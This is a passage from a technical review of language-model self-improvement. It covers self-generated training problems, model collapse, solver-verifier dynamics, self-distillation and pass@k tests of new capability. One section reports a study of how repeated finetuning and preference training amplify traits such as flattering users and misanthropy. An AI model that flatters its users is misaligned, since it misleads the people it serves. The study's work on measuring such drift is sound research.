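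The problems helped even when most of the proposer's answers were wrong, as long as the problems were well formed and suitably difficult. So the model can write useful exercises for problems it can't solve itself. But Sundaram and colleagues still need hard problems with known answers to measure progress, and they have to train several solvers to calculate each reward. In their comparison, rewards based only on the model's own signals were less stable and often led to less varied questions.

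### From practice tasks to hand-written ones

A model trained on problems it writes itself can get better at those problems without improving much at anything else. Schröder measured this in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (November 2026) with a separate exam that no part of the training process could use.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote programs in Lua, a small programming language, and predicted what they would print. An interpreter ran the programs, and the model trained on those whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. Its accuracy on 2,040 test questions rose from 5.1% to 13.2% over four rounds, averaged over four independent runs. The first round added 5.1 points and the second added 1.6, but the gains in the last two rounds were small enough that they could have been chance. On types of program that no earlier test had used,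 accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 4.6%.

The second experiment was about editing files with typed commands in the text editor Vim. Vim can show whether an edit produced the desired file, but it can't supply a correct edit. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model therefore wrote tasks based on the user manual and provided most of the solutions, so the experiment was largely distillation.

After training on tasks that followed the manual section by section, the small model passed 62.5% of attempts at new tasks from the same generator, up from 11.2%. On 100 hand-written examination tasks, its pass rate rose only from 0% to 1.8%, while the larger model passed 62.3% of its attempts.

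A different way of writing tasks transferred better. The larger model first chose the starting and finished files, then had to find commands that turned one into the other, and wrote the request last. With about a third as many training examples, the small model passed 3.5% of its exam attempts. The gain on hand-written tasks was still only about a fifth of the gain on generated ones.

The examination was very hard for a model of this size. On 228 easier hand-written exercises, the same kind of training raised the share of successful attempts from 15% to 41%. Almost all of the improvement was on exercises that tested a single idea. Schröder also trained models on the same solutions, but paired each one with the request from a different task. These models failed every examination attempt, so the models trained on the original pairs had learned more than how to use the editor's commands.

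### What games and formal proof provide

AlphaZero did not need a reward for choosing suitable problems, because a program that plays against itself always faces an equally strong opponent. However good it becomes, it wins about half the games that aren't drawn. The rules of the game determine every result, and each practice game is an example of the task the program is supposed to master.

Formal proofs can be checked just as exactly, but there is no opponent, so someone has to supply the statements to prove. It would be easy to generate endless statements that are true but useless, such as 47 × 36 = 1,692. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier system, Minimo, which trains one model to suggest conjectures and another to prove them.

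Google DeepMind's AlphaProof takes most of its problems from people. It searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and trains on the proofs it finds. To give it enough problems, a language model translated about a million math problems written by people into Lean. A faulty translation can still be useful, because it is often a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. During the contest, it also generated variations of the problems and trained on those until it found full proofs. The variations were relevant practice because they were based on the contest problems, and Lean checked that the proofs were correct.

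Most other tasks lack at least one of these advantages. Huang and colleagues doubt that R-Zero would work for creative writing or conversation, where no answer is clearly right. Python can check answers dependably, but it doesn't determine which programs are worth writing. Wei and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of the language but not what real software contains, so their own method starts from existing projects.

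According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), earlier methods in which models write their own problems often do poorly on questions about the world because they lack varied data and access to tools. In *Dr. Zero*, a proposer writes questions for a solver that can use a search engine, so both roles can draw on information that the model never learned.

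## What happens over many rounds

Lee and colleagues' addition loop ran for 60 rounds and SECToR for 22. But ReST-EM made PaLM 2 worse at programming in its second round, and R-Zero's mathematics scores fell in the fourth. One reason loops fail is that each model trains on only a sample of the previous model's outputs. The sample leaves out some of what that model could have produced, so more is lost with every round.

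### Training on unselected outputs

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied this loss without any selection of the generated data. They describe an early stage of model collapse, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

Models trained on each other's output over many rounds lose rare words mainly because every sample is finite. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words, and each model trains on 10,000 words written by the one before, the chance that the word is missing from the next sample is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the models learn only from the latest sample, a missing word never comes back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that common words last longer,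 roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the original text. A word that appeared 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

The same thing happens to a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and so on. The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average slightly too small:

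expected new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance.

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains, and after 1,000 generations only 0.004%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues prove their result for the corrected version. The expected variance then stays the same, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero because the random changes multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its starting value. The average across runs doesn't fall because a few runs have very large variances.

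In this example, collapse takes roughly n rounds, where n is the number of examples per round, as Suresh and colleagues found. With thousands of examples per round, sampling noise alone can't explain why a loop fails after three or four rounds, although rare content can disappear immediately.

Language models degraded faster. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For each later generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on text the previous generation had produced. Later generations predicted real articles less well. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The decline was probably faster because the researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. When they kept a random 10%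 of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data in every round with adding new data to it. Their mathematical analysis covers linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d inputs to T noisy examples. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the error after the first round is

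C = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is C × n. If all data stay in the training set, it is

C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds C × π²/6, or about 1.64 C. The noise from round i affects only a share 1/i of the data at that point, and squaring that share gives 1/i². If the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's outputs, the terms are 1/i instead, and the error keeps growing slowly:

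| Rounds | Replace all data | Latest model's outputs only, growing dataset | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 C | 1.00 C | 1.00 C |
| 10 | 10.00 C | 2.93 C | 1.55 C |
| 100 | 100.00 C | 5.19 C | 1.63 C |

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters showed the same pattern. The researchers trained the models on short children's stories, and in each round the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the old ones were kept. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit did not depend on human text. Keeping the old data helped less with images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

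Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare content a more realistic threat than complete failure, since developers don't normally throw away all their old data.

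Larger samples can also limit the damage. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that if the sample doubles every round, the error in estimating a Gaussian's mean never exceeds twice its initial value, even without the original data. But after ten doublings, a round needs 1,024 times as much data as the first.

How much original data is enough to prevent collapse remains unclear. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from each other. A model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources.

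### When the model is its own judge

Selection can make a model better than the one that generated its data, but if the model also does the selecting, the gap between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them shrinks as its answers improve. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this with two equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*.

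They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its answers, so lower values are better. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is for a single sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is for an answer selected from several samples. To select it, the model discards the answers it scores badly and picks the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and training changes the two uncertainties at the rates

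dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t is the number of rounds, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞) e^(−k(α − β)t),

where G₀ is the initial gap and G∞ = b/k is what remains at the end. Over the whole run, the solver's uncertainty falls by

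α/(α − β) × (G₀ − G∞).

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7, with b = 0. If the verifier doesn't improve at all, the solver stops at 0.7. If it improves a third as fast as the solver, both end at 0.55. In the second case, the solver gains more than the original gap because the verifier also improves during training.

Sun and colleagues fitted such curves to ten rounds of training, and in the main experiments the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. For a one-billion-parameter model without specialised mathematics training, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per round. At that rate, about half the total improvement comes in the first three rounds and 91% in the first ten. A version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning had much less left to gain.

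The good fit is only moderate evidence for the theory, because many levelling-off curves would fit ten points well. Uncertainty can also fall when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, but in these experiments accuracy rose too. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on the GSM8K training problems.

A better source of answers can raise the limit. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with solutions from the larger model DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 53% on MATH, up from 49% without them, and Phi-4-mini reached about 46%. The equations predict that only the total amount of outside data matters, not when it is added. This was roughly true, but Llama scored 53.5% with all the outside data in the first round and 51.3% with all of it in the eighth.

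### How little outside help is enough

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how often outside answers have to be correct if an exact checker selects the model's own answers. In each round of their method, the model tries every problem several times, and its correct answers enter the training set. An outside source then answers the problems the model failed. Only a fraction β of these outside answers need to be correct, and nobody has to know which ones. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

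The method resembles boosting, which combines many weak classifiers by concentrating each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Unlike boosting, which uses reliable data, this method trains a strong learner on unreliable data.

A single correct outside answer can be enough for a problem. Once the model has trained on it, the model sometimes reproduces it, the checker recognises it, and more correct copies enter the training set. The share of problems still without a usable answer shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. With suitable weights on the outside answers, the model reaches an accuracy of 1 − ε on its training problems after at most about

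(ln(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

rounds. For 95% accuracy, this gives 58 rounds if 10% of the outside answers are correct and 570 rounds if only 1% are. With 7,000 problems and 10% correct answers, the model also needs about 170 attempts per problem in each round.

The theorem assumes that the model reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data exactly and that the outside source gets a fraction β right even on the hardest remaining problems. It covers only the training problems, which a model could solve by memorising the answers. Amin and colleagues therefore tested the method with five rounds of training on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows its accuracy on new problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises:

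| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Its correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its correct answers and outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Its correct answers and outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Without selection, the model got worse. Outside answers clearly helped on GSM8K, and concentrating them on problems the model had failed helped a little more. On MBPP, which had only 374 training problems, the differences among the last three rows are small.

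The outside source was the original Gemma model, with a fixed number of attempts to divide among the failed problems, so it could try each one more often when there were fewer of them. The researchers used the known answers to find its correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows the value of extra attempts on hard problems, and perhaps of returning to the original model, more than that of help from a different source.

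### Repeated training and personality

Repeated training could also exaggerate a model's other tendencies, such as flattering its users. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including superstitious optimism, misanthropy and a mystical tone called "bliss". (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show a trait, had it generate text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle.

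The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth cycle onwards. With enough data, bliss persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Amplification depended on small details. A model first trained on 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious over the cycles and ended up writing mostly lucky emojis, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

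Preference training had a different effect. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to make one answer more likely than another. Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and kept training the latest model. The traits grew reliably because each round pushed the model further in the same direction. When they trained a fresh copy in each round instead, the traits mostly stopped growing.

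Restarting from the base model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, may therefore prevent some unwanted drift. But Roe and colleagues studied tone and beliefs, and did not filter their fine-tuning data for better answers. Their results don't imply that training on correct solutions leaves a model's abilities unchanged.

### Correct answers that teach bad habits

A model can learn a worse way of reasoning even if a filter removes every example with a wrong final answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which one copy of a model sees a correct solution and a second copy learns to imitate the first without seeing the solution.

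They first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 100 mathematics problems with and without a solution in the prompt. Without one, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 183 times. With the full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
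|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

A model that is given the solution has no need to check its steps or try another approach. The next model, trained on this output, learns the same confidence but has to work without the solution. STaR's hints create a similar mismatch, though GPT-J was far weaker to begin with and still learned from them.

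To test whether the missing expressions of doubt mattered, Kim and colleagues penalised ten such words during ordinary reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than with self-distillation. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), four models also did worse on AIME 2024 after training on their own solutions without expressions of uncertainty. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so some of these drops amount to just two.

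The same kind of self-distillation had improved models in chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower range of questions. The chemistry collection has only six main types of question, and its test uses the same types, while the mathematics collection has 14,000 different problems and the tests come from elsewhere. When the researchers trained another model on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its training score and made its answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, self-distillation fell behind reinforcement learning.

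Repetition made the problem worse. In some versions of the method, the copy that sees the solution also changes during training. As the model becomes more confident, this copy gives the model even more confident answers to imitate. Accuracy fell less when Kim and colleagues kept the copy fixed.

### Why variety falls, and what can preserve it

Filtering for correct answers also reduces variety. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and method A gives the right answer 90% of the time and method B 60% of the time. Among the correct answers, A outnumbers B by 3 to 2. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. After five rounds, A makes up 88% of attempts, and after ten rounds 98%. This raises average accuracy, but the model may no longer solve problems on which only B works.

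In Amin and colleagues' programming experiment, five rounds of training on correct answers raised the share of training problems that Gemma 2 2B solved on a single attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%. But the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts slipped from 69.8% to 69.0%, so the model had become more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve.

Keeping original data can stop one method from taking over. If half of every training set consists of original examples that use A and B equally often, A levels off at about 59% of attempts. But the old examples also limit how often the model uses the better method. Lee and colleagues' loop could keep its old sums without this drawback because they were correct and used the same rule as longer ones.

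Fresh problems also help keep different methods in the training data, because where method A fails, the correct answers come from method B. A growing sample gives uncommon methods more chances to appear. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that when every round used the same amount of reward-filtered data, performance rose and then fell. When the amount grew each round, performance generally kept rising, with some decline after very extensive fine-tuning. The larger amounts also meant more training, so better variety may not be the only reason for the improvement.

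Exploration bonuses add to the reward for unusual answers. In a loop that trains on solutions, only correct answers should get the bonus, or the model could earn it with unusual mistakes. R-Zero likewise lowers the reward for similar questions, but Huang and colleagues still suspect that falling variety contributed to its decline.

Averaging an updated model's weights with those of earlier versions slows change and can preserve some of the old behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily stop a harmful trend. In one version of Kim and colleagues' experiment, the copy that saw the solutions was a running average that moved only 5% of the way towards the latest model at each update. Even so, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a fixed copy.

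### Do the gains always stop after a few rounds?

According to a 2024 objection, gains from training a language model on its own outputs always run out after two or three rounds. The model learns to produce only its better answers, and soon it can't rank those answers by quality. Games were the exception, because play keeps producing new positions to learn from.

The results so far are mixed:

| Loop | Check on the answers | Problems | How long it improved |
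|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | Model's own judgement | Fixed set | A few rounds |
| ReST-EM, programming | Test cases | Fixed set | One round |
| R-Zero, 4B | Vote | New ones each round | Three rounds |
| SECToR | Vote and swapped sums | Longer each round | 22 rounds |
| Lee and colleagues, ordinary addition | Answer length | Longer each round | About 60 rounds |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Known answers and tests | Large fixed set | Thousands of training steps |

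The loops that lasted had both mostly correct training answers and a large supply of problems that the model had not yet mastered. R-Zero kept generating new problems, but its labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. ReST-EM checked answers with exact tests but probably overfitted its small set of programming problems. In the two addition loops, the filters were imperfect, but most answers were right because each new problem was only one digit longer. The doubling theorem of Huang, Wen and colleagues relies on the same condition.

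Counting rounds can also be misleading because they vary so much in size. One ReST-EM round on MATH used 240,000 sampled solutions, while one training step of R1-Zero used 512. R1-Zero's whole run produced 5.3 million answers, as many as about 22 of those ReST-EM rounds, which is still far more than two or three. The model improved greatly over the run.

The objection is fairly accurate for loops in which a model judges its own answers to a fixed set of problems. But it was already wrong as a general rule in 2024, because SECToR had completed its 22 rounds in 2023.

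## Testing whether a capability is new

Researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem to distinguish a new capability from sharpening. If the base model keeps failing on a problem that the trained model solves, the capability may be new.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is

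1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions is the true value.

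For a whole collection, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out, the expected pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all problems. This average can hide opposite changes. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
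| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven. Results like this are the main evidence that training only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce.

### What many failures can prove

Failing all 128 attempts at a single problem is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128), so it will usually seem unable to solve it. After 128 straight failures, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a GRPO group of 16 attempts has a 31% chance of containing a correct answer, so training would often have correct answers to reinforce.

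Testing a model on many similar problems gives stronger evidence. If it fails all 12,800 attempts at 100 problems, its average success rate is probably below about 0.023%.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32. But with so few attempts, a test can't distinguish a model that rarely solves a problem from one that can't solve it at all.

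### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The outside signal in training was a check against known answers or a test suite. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts.

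In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems: 1 attempt | Training problems: 256 attempts | Test problems: 1 attempt | Test problems: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
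| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on its training problems, the model solved fewer within 256 attempts, although it became four times as likely to solve them on the first attempt. On the test problems, most of the gain in first-attempt success came in the first 150 training steps and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later, so stopping early would have avoided much of the loss. Three of the five other training algorithms the researchers tried matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the test problems.

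Yue and colleagues also listed the individual problems each model solved, because averages can't show whether a trained model solves anything new. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

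The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. They were about as likely as the base model's own more typical solutions, which the researchers take as a sign that the reasoning was already in the base model. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and the measure averages over all tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a decisive idea that the base model would write once in a million times changes the measure by only about 1.4%.

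Pass@k can rise when a model learns something from outside. In a control experiment, a Qwen model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts.

#### A formal account

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe sharpening mathematically for loops with no outside signal at all. The model rewards an answer y to a question x by how likely it already considers that answer:

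r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing y. A sharpened model puts most of its probability on y\*(x), the full answer with the highest reward.

This can be a real improvement, because a model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer but can't easily find the most likely one. Suppose it starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of these answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it always writes the same ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it starts with A and misses the most likely answer, which starts with B.

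In the simplest method, the model samples several answers per question and trains on the likeliest. How many it needs depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1 / π(y\*(x) | x).

If the best answer has a probability of 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and almost all of it comes from the questions where the best answer is rare. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and looks up probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C. Sharpening therefore can't reach answers that the base model practically never writes. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this limit, if the trainable models have a suitable structure.

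The theory doesn't cover whether the likeliest answer is right, but in experiments it often was. Choosing the likeliest of 50 sampled answers was more accurate than picking the likeliest token at each step in many combinations of seven models and six tasks.

#### A loop with an exact check

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran two rounds of self-training on small programs that transform text. The model, a version of Qwen3-4B, sees two examples of a change to a name, date or email address and writes a program that makes the same change. The outside signal is an interpreter that runs each program on further, hidden examples. The model trains only on its own programs that pass. The results on two sets of 200 tasks were:

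| | Easier tasks: 8 attempts | Easier tasks: 64 attempts | Harder tasks: 8 attempts | Harder tasks: 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The original model was ahead at 64 attempts in all four independent runs. Strozzi calls this outcome "amplification", another word for sharpening. Averaged over the four runs, the score for eight attempts on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round but only 1.9 in the second.

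The model also scored zero on some types of task that it could sometimes solve, because the test had only three to five examples of each type. With more examples, it solved between 5% and 38% of them. A rise from one of these zeros would look like a new ability, even though the model could already solve some tasks of that type.

Strozzi cautions that an exact check may itself limit a loop to what the base model can already do, because it reinforces only programs that the model has already found. The training design probably also contributed to the loss at 64 attempts, since each round used only data from that round.

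### The case for new capability

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning, if run for long enough, can find strategies that the base model cannot reach. The outside signal was again an automatic check of the answers, but training covered a wide mix of tasks and ran for thousands of steps. According to Strozzi's summary, pass@k rose at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved problems on which the base model had scored zero. It also solved graph-colouring problems larger than any in its training.

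Long training is fragile. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up, reports that extending one run made the model suddenly worse at competitive programming. The penalty for moving away from a reference model can also grow sharply while progress stalls. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with the latest model and restarted the optimiser, which calculates the weight updates. ProRL's gains also level off, as its developer, NVIDIA, later found, and the company turned to sampling more attempts.

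ProRL's training data are varied, so it is hard to tell where a new ability came from. Strozzi also suspects that some of the zeros are false. A narrower experiment addresses both objections better.

#### From zero to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems. Part of it comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. The researchers turned the game into their own programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one type of puzzle, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

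Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward made no progress because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but almost no program passed every test.

But it had brought the model close enough for an occasional full success. When the researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The model made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over those 450 steps, so even one success in 1,000 would have provided more than 300 correct programs to learn from.

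The base model scored zero on a test set of 100 puzzles, so its score doesn't reflect just one unlucky problem. The outside signal also gave more information than a pass or fail for the whole program, because the number of tests passed shows which failed programs came closer to passing.

The comparison does not show whether every solution required training, because the base model made independent attempts without using the results of earlier tests. A search that repeatedly revised the best program so far might have found some solutions without any training.

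On another group of DELTA problems, which involve simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but they mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution.

#### Searching documents

Databricks' *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by searching collections of documents. One task was to write biomedical reports, which were scored by how many of the expected facts they contained. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher on average than the original model's best in sixteen.

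On a different search task, the original model failed some of the training questions in all 16 attempts. After training, which excluded these questions, the model solved 37.2% of them at least once.

Sixteen failed attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a question, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 new attempts without any training. Part of the 37.2% is therefore probably due to chance. The original model also often used up its limit of 200 search steps without reaching an answer, so some of the improvement may come from searching more efficiently.

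KARL also had more outside help than the other loops. The documents contained facts the model didn't know, the training questions came with answers based on those documents, and other AI models removed ambiguous or wrong questions.

#### Giving hard problems more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the usual check against known answers but changes what training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, the chance of solving a problem. The new method, MaxRL, approximates maximising log p. Since

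log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, this amounts to improving pass@k for every k at once. In practice, the method uses only the first T terms, and T grows with the number of attempts per problem. All these methods move the model in the direction that raises p, but with different weights:

| Chance of solving the problem | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL with T = 16 |
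|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives a nearly solved problem as much weight as a nearly impossible one. The researchers suspect that this is one reason the model stops solving problems it used to solve only rarely.

They trained two Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four collections. MaxRL raised pass@k above both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight cases, while GRPO fell clearly behind the base model at large k. So training on correct answers doesn't have to cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. But a higher pass@k doesn't by itself prove a new ability, because the base model may already have solved the extra problems at a very low rate.

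Yuan and colleagues' string functions are also evidence on this side, since the trained model's lead grew as both models got more attempts.

### Gains that have other causes

#### Random rewards and leaked tests

Some models improve even when they are trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after this kind of training. The model gained 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so the 21.4 points must come from something the model already had.

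Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or became worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved. One explanation is that the clipping in GRPO strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

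*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even rewarding wrong answers raised the Qwen model's score on MATH-500. Memorisation can't explain every gain, because in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) the model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, where the researchers saw no signs of it. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it had probably learned to present its answers properly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so an unsuitable prompt can lower the starting score and make any training look effective.

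Random rewards can also serve as a control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to measure how much training can improve a model's performance when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If correct rewards do no better than random ones, the training has probably taught the model nothing new about the task.

#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model's rare correct answers were lucky guesses. Among the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. So did five of six of the hardest AIME 2024 problems, and one more was unclear.

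Such checks are difficult, though. One solution printed as an example of correct reasoning counts the residents of a town who own four different things. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer, 73, is right partly by luck, because the two errors cancel out when the solution subtracts one total from the other.

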